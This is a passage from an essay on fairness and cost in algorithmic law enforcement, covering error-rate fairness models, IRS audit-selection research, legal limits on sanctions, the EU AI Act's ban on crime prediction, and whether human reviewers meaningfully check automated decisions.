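A strict ranking avoids some of these problems by stating which value takes priority when two conflict. It is most clearly useful when options tie on the higher-ranked values. For example, Kleiman's method threatens one person first. If two people are similar, choosing who goes first by public lottery deters them as well as any other order and costs almost nothing. A planner who ranks equal treatment anywhere on the list, even last, will therefore hold the lottery.

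A ranking uses lower values only to break ties, though, and ties are rare, so the top value can override all the others. If the top value is to punish as few innocent people as possible, the best policy under that ranking is to close the courts. A ranking therefore works only for conditions that a government can fully satisfy, such as a limit on the size of a fine.

Even then it can waste money. Suppose a government ranks a $500 cap on sanctions first, deterrence second and cost third. It will try to catch every offender, which costs $1,000 per head in the numerical example. The expected sanction will be $500, so a quarter of the population will obey the law, preventing $250 of harm per head. Cost should not rank last, because the money could have prevented other harms.

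Agencies more often put cost first. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) design a rule for turning risk scores into decisions when an organisation can carry out only a fixed number of interventions. They assign weights to missed cases, false alarms and unequal treatment of groups, then find the cutoff score that minimizes the weighted total. If that cutoff would select more people than the organisation can handle, the rule raises it until the number fits.

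Singh and colleagues found that the capacity limit determined the cutoff in more than 80 percent of the combinations they tested. Suppose an agency can investigate only 250 people. If one set of weights calls for 400 investigations and another calls for 600, the agency will investigate the same top 250 people either way. They conclude that an organisation has to subordinate fairness to its capacity if it wants a rule it can use. This is sensible advice for an official who can't change the budget, but a legislature has reason to debate the budget and the weights together, because the weights may change nothing once the budget is fixed.

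A government needs more than one method. Constraints suit obligations the state owes each person, such as a limit on undeserved punishment. Prices suit burdens that vary in degree, such as time lost to a tax inspection, and they give the planner a reason to reduce a burden even when it is already within its limit. A ranking can break ties and establish in advance which constraint gives way when the government can't meet them all.

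### Is fairness between groups free?

A legislature might also require courts to make mistakes equally often for different groups. In the dispute over COMPAS, an imperfect score could not satisfy two standards of fairness at once because the groups had different rearrest rates. That argument takes the rates as given, but *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) examines what changes if people decide whether to offend partly based on how the court treats them.

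In their model, members of two groups differ in what they gain from crime and what they could earn honestly. A court sees imperfect evidence about each person and wants only to minimize crime. Suppose the evidence comes in three strengths.

| Strength of evidence | Share of guilty people | Share of innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Strong | 50% | 5% |

As with the tests for drunk drivers, deterrence is strongest when the gap between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's is widest. If the court convicts only on strong evidence, the gap is 50 minus 5, or 45 percentage points. If it also convicts on medium evidence, the gap is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. If it convicts everyone, there is no gap. The court should therefore convict on medium evidence.

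None of this depends on how much a group's members gain from crime, so the court should use the same rule for both groups. It will then convict 20 percent of innocent people in each, so the groups will have the same false positive rate. They will also have the same false negative rate, the share of guilty people the court acquits. Jung and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumptions, so a court that aims only to reduce crime will equalize both error rates even if no one requires it to.

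This equality requires different standards of proof for different groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in group A offend, and 100 of the 1,000 people in group B. In group A, 60 guilty people and 120 innocent ones face medium evidence, so a defendant facing it has a 33 percent chance of being guilty. In group B, 30 guilty people and 135 innocent ones face it, so the chance is only 18 percent. If the court convicted everyone with at least a 30 percent chance of guilt, it would convict on medium evidence in group A but not in group B. Innocent people in group A would then be four times as likely to be convicted as those in group B, because of what other members of their group had done. Jung and colleagues point out that people can't control which group they belong to, so holding it against them does nothing to discourage crime.

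Equal error rates limit the difference between the groups without limiting the errors themselves, so the court's objective still does little to protect innocent people. With the same numbers, most of the people the court convicts on medium evidence in both groups did nothing wrong.

Nurhan and Short, by contrast, find that equal false positive rates generally do not minimize crime. They insist on one standard of proof for everyone, which they think many societies' ethical standards require. The judge in their model also estimates guilt using the crime rate of society as a whole, so that belonging to a group with more crime does not count against a defendant.

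The key assumption is that evidence is equally informative about both groups. Jung and colleagues assume this in their main result and show that the result can fail without it. Nurhan and Short let both the quality of the evidence and the rate of police investigation differ between groups.

Suppose that 35 percent of innocent people in group B, instead of 15 percent, have medium evidence against them, perhaps because a face-matching program often confuses members of the group with one another. Medium evidence is then more common among innocent members of group B than among guilty ones, so convicting on it would weaken deterrence. To minimize crime, the court should convict on medium evidence only in group A. It will then convict 20 percent of innocent people in group A and 5 percent in group B. The court could equalize these rates by requiring strong evidence for every conviction, but the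 gap that deters people in group A would shrink from 60 points to 45.

The differences can be extreme. In one case Nurhan and Short describe, minimizing crime means convicting everyone the police investigate in one group while acquitting some of those they investigate in the other. Sometimes no choice of sanction and standard of proof will equalize the rates. Where equality is possible, requiring it can help or harm both groups. In Nurhan and Short's simulations, the legislator and the judge adjust the sanction and the standard of proof to equalize the rates, and innocent people in both groups receive either less total punishment or more, depending on the weights in the objective.

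Whether this kind of fairness weakens deterrence therefore depends partly on how reliable the evidence is for different people. If it is equally reliable for everyone, a legislature can require equal error rates without weakening deterrence. If it is less reliable for some people, requiring equal error rates loses some deterrence, and better evidence about those people would reduce the loss.

Equal rules in court also don't solve the problem with hit rates. Jung and colleagues extend their model to police who maximize successful searches, and show that such police can produce either the least or the most crime that any division of searches would allow.

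### Which unpaid tax should auditors look for?

US tax audits offer a test with real data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of returns, so it uses algorithms to help choose which ones. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

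Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. They traced much of the gap among claimants to the objective of the main programme for auditing them, which looked for people who had claimed too much in credits rather than people who had paid too little tax overall.

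Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a nephew as a dependent child and receives $4,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the income from a business, gaining $2,000 in undeserved credits and avoiding $9,000 in tax. An algorithm that selects returns by excess credits will choose the first claimant, and one that selects them by total loss to the treasury will choose the second. In the data, Black claimants' returns seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children, while the claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black. When the simulated algorithm selected returns by total underpayment, it chose Black claimants for audit at a lower rate than other claimants. It also found more unpaid tax from the same number of audits, though each audit cost more.

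In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues ran a similar test for income. In the random audits, people with higher incomes were more likely to have underpaid, and those with the highest incomes had underpaid the most. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than almost anyone except people earning close to $1 million.

The researchers trained programs to choose about 1.1 million returns a year, or 0.644 percent of the total. Some predicted whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and others predicted the amount underpaid. The researchers also tried adding fairness constraints. The table compares four versions of one kind of program.

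| What the program predicts | Fairness constraint | Audits that find no significant underpayment | Unpaid tax found | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any underpayment over $200 | None | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $80 million |
| Any underpayment over $200 | Audit rate may not fall as income rises | 4.0% | $3.00 billion | $100 million |
| Any underpayment over $200 | Underpayers face the same audit risk at every income | 12.4% | $0.69 billion | $150 million |
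| Amount of underpayment | None | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $500 million |

The version in the top row has a hit rate of over 96 percent, but it never audits the richest fifth of taxpayers. Their underpayments are harder to predict, so a program that maximizes its hit rate avoids them. The constraint in the second row costs little revenue, but the program does no more than the constraint requires. It concentrates on people with incomes a little below the middle and audits everyone richer at exactly the same rate. The constraint in the third row loses most of the revenue.

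Changing the target works better than adding either constraint. The program in the bottom row shifts audits towards people with high incomes and finds more than three times as much unpaid tax. In this case, the change improves both fairness and revenue for the IRS, because the original objective was a poor proxy for what the agency wanted.

Much of the burden of the new objective falls on honest taxpayers. The number of audits that find no significant underpayment rises from about 39,000 a year to about 262,000. Someone who considered only fairness between rich and poor would miss this increase. If each needless audit were given a dollar value, the change might still be acceptable, since the tax found rises by about $32,000 for every additional needless audit. Black and colleagues also leave open whether pursuing large sums would weaken deterrence among people who underpay by small amounts.

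Better prediction would not necessarily solve these problems. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that when an agency can choose only a few people, a more accurate ranking widens the differences between groups. Suppose two groups' risks follow bell curves whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. If an accurate ranking selects half of the lower-risk group, it selects a share 1.4 times as large from the higher-risk group. If the agency has only enough staff to select 2 percent of the lower-risk group, the ratio rises to almost 3. A less accurate ranking selects more people by chance, which narrows the gap. Moon and colleagues tested this with data on child welfare and cancer care, not enforcement, but audits are at least as scarce. It would be foolish for an agency to make its predictions worse on purpose, but it can reconsider whether it is predicting the right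 thing.

### When the cheapest audits look best

The results in the table are for a fixed number of audits. Black and colleagues also tested a fixed budget of $125 million, with each program choosing the returns with the highest expected gain per dollar spent. Every program then selected low-income taxpayers almost exclusively, including those that predicted the amount of underpayment. An audit of a taxpayer in the top tenth of incomes can cost the IRS 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit.

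The potential revenue is a reason to choose audits this way. The researchers estimate that such audits would find about $20 billion of unpaid tax for $125 million. That estimate may be too favourable, because the figures for unpaid tax come from thorough random audits, while the figures for cost come from ordinary ones, many of which consist of a letter asking for documents.

These audits are cheap for the IRS partly because the taxpayer does the work, and as with Robodebt, the agency doesn't count the taxpayer's hours, only its own. If nobody answers the letter, the IRS treats that as an admission. In one study of mail audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, up to 75 percent ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undelivered or unanswered, or the reply was insufficient. The IRS often withholds the refund in the meantime, and some families need that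 money for rent.

Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, set out an objective that would count both. For each group of taxpayers, they add the money an audit brings in to the extra tax people report because they fear an audit, and subtract the agency's costs. They also subtract what audited taxpayers lose, in money and trouble, multiplied by a weight that reflects how much a dollar matters to people like them.

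Suppose the agency must choose between these two audits, where a dollar counts as 1 when it goes to the public.

| | Low-income taxpayer | High-income taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Money collected | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra tax reported by others | $200 | $1,000 |
| Agency's cost | $50 | $2,000 |
| Taxpayer's loss, including time and worry | $1,300 | $5,500 |
| Net benefit if the taxpayer's dollar counts as 1 | −$150 | −$1,500 |
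| Net benefit if the taxpayer's dollar counts as 0.5 | $500 | $1,250 |

The low-income audit collects eight times as much money per dollar spent. If everyone's dollar counts equally, neither audit is worth doing. If a dollar matters half as much to the high-income taxpayer as to everyone else, only the high-income audit is worth doing. Researchers can estimate most of the figures in the table, but the weight on each person's dollar is a value judgement, and in this case it determines whom the agency audits.

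### What no formula supplies

A formula can use only what somebody has measured. Black and colleagues had records of the auditors' hours but not of the hours that taxpayers spent looking for documents. A planner who leaves out such a harm in effect counts it as zero. A rough guess will usually be closer to the truth, but it is easier to challenge than an official figure, so agencies have a reason to prefer the figures they already have.

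Measures also get worse when people have a reason to manipulate them, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse manipulation by the people being scored. In one example, an applicant can satisfy a score by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by exaggerating their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs the applicant a further 2. If the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, lying costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies and the asset figures become uninformative. If the chance is 40 percent, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. A proxy can therefore remain useful as a target if someone checks it, but checking costs money and will sometimes lead to false accusations against honest people.

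Officials can also manipulate a measure meant to protect the public. Suppose a police force wrongly accuses 100 of the 1,000 innocent people it investigates in one group, and a new rule requires it to halve that rate. It could gather better evidence, or it could investigate another 1,000 people in the group who are obviously innocent and clear them all. The second approach would cut the rate from 10 to 5 percent, but the same 100 people would still face false accusations, and the force would have needlessly investigated another 1,000. A limit on the number of wrongful accusations would prevent this, but the force might then stop recording some of them.

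Someone also has to choose the weights. Nurhan and Short suggest that different choices may partly explain why otherwise similar societies punish differently. They also find that a society with no fixed view of the weights can sometimes choose them so that equal error rates follow automatically from the objective. Such weights are worked out backwards from the desired result, which may then be mistaken for a discovery that fairness is efficient. They warn that these weights may also lead to very severe sanctions or low standards of proof. A legislature should therefore examine the policies its weights would produce before adopting the weights, and publish both.

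The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection secret, but it has disclosed that its main programme for auditing claimants looks for excess credits. Voters can form a view about that choice without knowing the selection formula.

Some values are not quantities. Suppose a hearing costs $200, and one hearing in a hundred overturns a wrongful $1,000 fine. A planner who values hearings only for the errors they correct will value each at $10 and abolish them. But a person facing a fine is owed the chance to answer the accusation, even if the answer will probably change nothing. A legislature can protect this chance with a constraint that forbids any fine without a hearing, but it can't specify in the same way that the official must listen. An agency could comply by holding thousands of five-minute hearings in which the official has already decided, and still record that everyone was heard.

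## What limits does the law place on these systems?

A city can't fine a driver $10,000 for illegal parking if a court will strike the fine down, however much the city would save on attendants. Legal rules like this constrain a planner's choices. The oldest limit sanctions. Newer ones restrict what officials may do with a prediction about a person and require them to inform the public first.

### How large may a sanction be?

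The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines and cruel and unusual punishments. The Supreme Court first struck down a fine as excessive in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government tried to keep all of the money, though taking it abroad would have been legal if he had reported it. The court held, by five votes to four, that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offence.

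In 2019 the US Supreme Court confirmed that the constitutional ban on excessive fines also binds states and cities. A year later a federal appeals court applied the ban to parking tickets and upheld a $63 fine in Los Angeles. The test rules out only grossly disproportionate fines, so a $10,000 parking fine would almost certainly fail, but a city could raise its fines a good deal before a court intervened. Canada's Supreme Court has gone further in protecting poor offenders. In *R. v. Boudreault* (2018) it struck down a compulsory surcharge, often only $100 or $200 per offence, because judges could not waive it for people unable to pay.

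American courts have done much less to limit prison terms. In *Ewing v. California* (2003) the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life under California's three-strikes law for stealing three golf clubs. On the same day it let stand a sentence of 50 years to life for stealing about $150 worth of videotapes. According to the leading opinion in *Ewing*, the state was entitled to give weight to deterring and incapacitating repeat offenders.

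A limit applied in this way isn't entirely independent of the deterrence objective, because deterrence counts as a reason for finding a sentence proportionate. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a less serious crime may warrant a much heavier penalty if it is hard to detect, which is Becker's argument. Only one colleague joined that passage. Unlike a limit based on desert, Scalia's would rise if a city cut its police budget and so made crimes harder to detect.

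The court has set firmer limits on sentences for young offenders. Since 2010 it has barred states from sentencing anyone to life without parole for a crime other than homicide committed before the age of 18, partly because it considers the young less to blame. Canadian courts also review mandatory minimum sentences more strictly, asking whether a minimum would be grossly disproportionate for the offender before them or in any other case reasonably likely to arise. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a grossly disproportionate sentence can be inhuman, but expects to find one only rarely.

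All these courts examine the sanction but not the probability of detection. A driver can't have a ticket cancelled by showing that 99,900 other parking violations went unpunished. American defendants can object if the authorities singled them out by race, but they generally have to show that the authorities spared similar people of another race, and the authorities hold most of the records that would prove it.

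### Predicting a person's crimes

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban applies however accurate the system is. It took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban is based on the principle that the state should judge people on their actual behaviour.

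The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, so a European police force may use a program like PredPol. The Act's list of high-risk policing uses does not clearly include these forecasts either, which leaves the feedback loops in patrol data largely to other laws. The ban also excludes predictions about companies or administrative offences, and systems used only for national security.

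The word "solely" creates the largest gap in the ban. Police may use a program to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that any further element must be real, substantial and meaningful to take a system outside the ban. Chicago's old list would be a hard case. It scored people whom nobody suspected of a particular crime, but a police force might argue that past arrests are facts about conduct. A court would have to decide whether an arrest without a conviction is enough.

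Many benefit-fraud systems fall outside this ban because they deal with administrative offences, but a separate ban on social scoring may cover some of them. That second ban can apply when a score leads to treatment that is disproportionate to what the person did. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a city that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late. Another example is a tax authority that uses low income and dual nationality to sort parents suspected of child-benefit fraud, then stops their payments and demands money back. Police scoring is exempt if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the consequences are proportionate under criminal law.

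The Act generally treats risk scores that fall outside the ban on predicting crime as high-risk systems. It permits them subject to duties such as risk management, checks on data and human oversight. These duties also cover AI that helps judges research or apply the law. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A police force can avoid the ban by having an officer make the assessment with a program's help, and until the new date the Act's detailed rules for overseeing that program don't apply. Data-protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone.

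American rules against mistaken identification are piecemeal. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face match, and in 2024 the city settled his lawsuit. It agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The second rule covers line-ups like the one in Robert Dillon's case. Elsewhere the only safeguard may be a supplier's instruction. Vagle reports that the maker of the software that picked out Angela Lipps said police must corroborate a match independently. The department changed its AI policy only after her arrest.

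### Permission and disclosure

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, the home of PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. In practice, the ban requires public permission and sets a high standard of proof. The city council can still approve a system if it finds that the system is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias.

Local bans are easy to reverse, and they are hard to enforce when the council doesn't know a system is in use. New Orleans banned predictive policing and face recognition in 2020, then allowed face recognition again for violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of face-matching cameras, despite the city's limits. Residents who know about a system can act against it without a ban. *Why Canada needs AI regulation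 in criminal justice* (Sobowale, 2026) reports that more than 50 American cities cancelled licences for Flock Safety's number-plate readers in 2026.

Britain relies more on courts and on police forces' own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased. The ruling required better rules but did not stop police from using the technology, and in 2024 police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces. Local forces still choose their own AI tools. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, calls for a national body to set technical standards, so that private companies' commercial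 interests don't determine them.

Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* describes a White House framework under which federal policy would override state AI laws. However, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 excluded laws on states' own use of AI from its proposed override, which may protect rules for state police and courts. For example, a 2025 Virginia statute requires a human to make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and lets defendants challenge an AI system's recommendation by any means the law already allows.

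India's rules are stricter for courts than for police, at least in Kerala. In July 2025 the state's High Court forbade district judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments, and told courts to keep a record of every use of AI tools. India's 2023 data-protection law exempts work to prevent, detect or investigate crime from most of its requirements.

### What Ontario and an American task force recommend

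As of October 2026, no Canadian government had passed a law on how police or criminal courts use AI. That month, the Law Commission of Ontario published 29 recommendations after hearing from more than 1,400 people. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the commission wants mandatory public disclosure, an impact assessment for each system and continuous auditing. It also proposes provincial legislation that would set risk categories and adopt a precautionary principle. The commission's *Project Overview* adds a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body.

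The commission also wants Legal Aid Ontario to get more funding for defending cases that involve AI evidence, and to set up a centre to train lawyers and support test cases. This support may matter as much as the registry. The court let Eric Loomis dispute the facts behind his risk score, but few defendants can pay an expert to do that.

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, convened a task force that included police chiefs, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. Its guide for agencies, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), begins with the questions of what problem a tool would solve, how it would solve it and why a method without AI wouldn't work as well. To answer those questions about a crime map, a police department would have to say what its officers would do in the marked squares.

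The agency then screens for unacceptable uses, such as systems that decide on detention without the possibility of substantial human review or that remove a person's right to contest a decision. Other systems get separate ratings for risk and opportunity. Any system that influences a stop, arrest, bail decision or sentence is likely to count as a substantial risk, and needs independent testing, a community advisory committee and a full reassessment every year. The task force also treats an agency's savings as a weaker benefit when other people bear the risk of errors, as they did under Robodebt.

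The guide is voluntary, and the agency that wants the system does the rating. After a "yes" to one of the screening questions, the agency may still be able to proceed if it can document that it has fully removed the problem. If Ontario enacts its proposals, outsiders would be in charge of more of this process.

### Do human reviewers change the outcome?

Nearly all these rules depend on a person checking what the software proposes. In 2022, a committee of the British House of Lords said that humans must always make the final decision, but it also feared that they would defer to the machine, with the attitude that "the computer must be right" (Legal Futures, *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*).

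Some people who review automated decisions almost always approve them. Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks at job centres could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland abandoned the system after it was found unconstitutional.

Other reviewers intervene often and still miss many errors. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. Of the 42 matches they could analyse, operators rejected 16 as not credible, which spared some people a pointless stop. Officers lost four of the remaining 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. These numbers are small and come from early software.

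A high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency they received, which shows only that they weren't rubber-stamping them. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people for fraud and half of them are innocent. A reviewer who clears 100 of them at random will clear about 50 innocent people, and about half of those still accused will be innocent. A reviewer who clears 100 innocent people has the same rejection rate but clears twice as many innocent people.

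The task force wants agencies to record every override and the reason for it, and to publish how often overrides happen. That would expose a department whose officers never disagree with the software, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two reviewers in the example. A police force could tell them apart by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many each officer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

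Good review is also expensive. If each of the 1,000 cases needs two hours of an investigator's time at $50 an hour, checking them costs $100,000. An agency that bought the program to save on investigators will be tempted to allow much less time.

### When a limit protects a worse decision

When a law bans a program, people still have to make the decision it informed. A city that bans crime forecasts might send out patrol cars using the older maps, which were less fair on most measures in the Baltimore simulation. Most bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues predicted worse than an algorithm, and a law that protected such judges' discretion would leave some harmless defendants in jail and some victims unprotected. It would also protect decisions that are harder to audit, because researchers can test a program on thousands of old cases but can't do that with a person.

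It can be hard to tell whether a risk score makes more errors than officials would without it. The Dutch probation service used a score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year, until an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix the score or stop using it. Switching it off would add about 2,200 errors a year if probation officers working alone misjudged 30 percent of cases, but would remove about 2,200 if they misjudged 20 percent. The investigation also found outdated data and breaches of privacy law, which were reasons to act whatever the officers' error rate.

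Defenders of strict limits can reply that audits protect people only if someone carries them out, and police forces and suppliers have often kept outsiders from doing so. Software also spreads errors further than a prejudiced sergeant, who affects one district. Chicago's later lists scored about 400,000 people by the same rule. Part of the case for the EU ban doesn't depend on accuracy, because a person who has done nothing can object to police attention even when the forecast is good.

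The argument from accuracy is stronger against permanent bans on tools such as patrol maps and bail scores, because officials have to make those predictions anyway. The task force advises agencies to compare a system with the best other use of the same resources, and to pilot it against current practice before adopting it. Ontario's precautionary principle would put the burden of proof on the new system. A legislature could accept that and still require police and judges to keep the same records of their unaided decisions, so that the comparison covers human error too.
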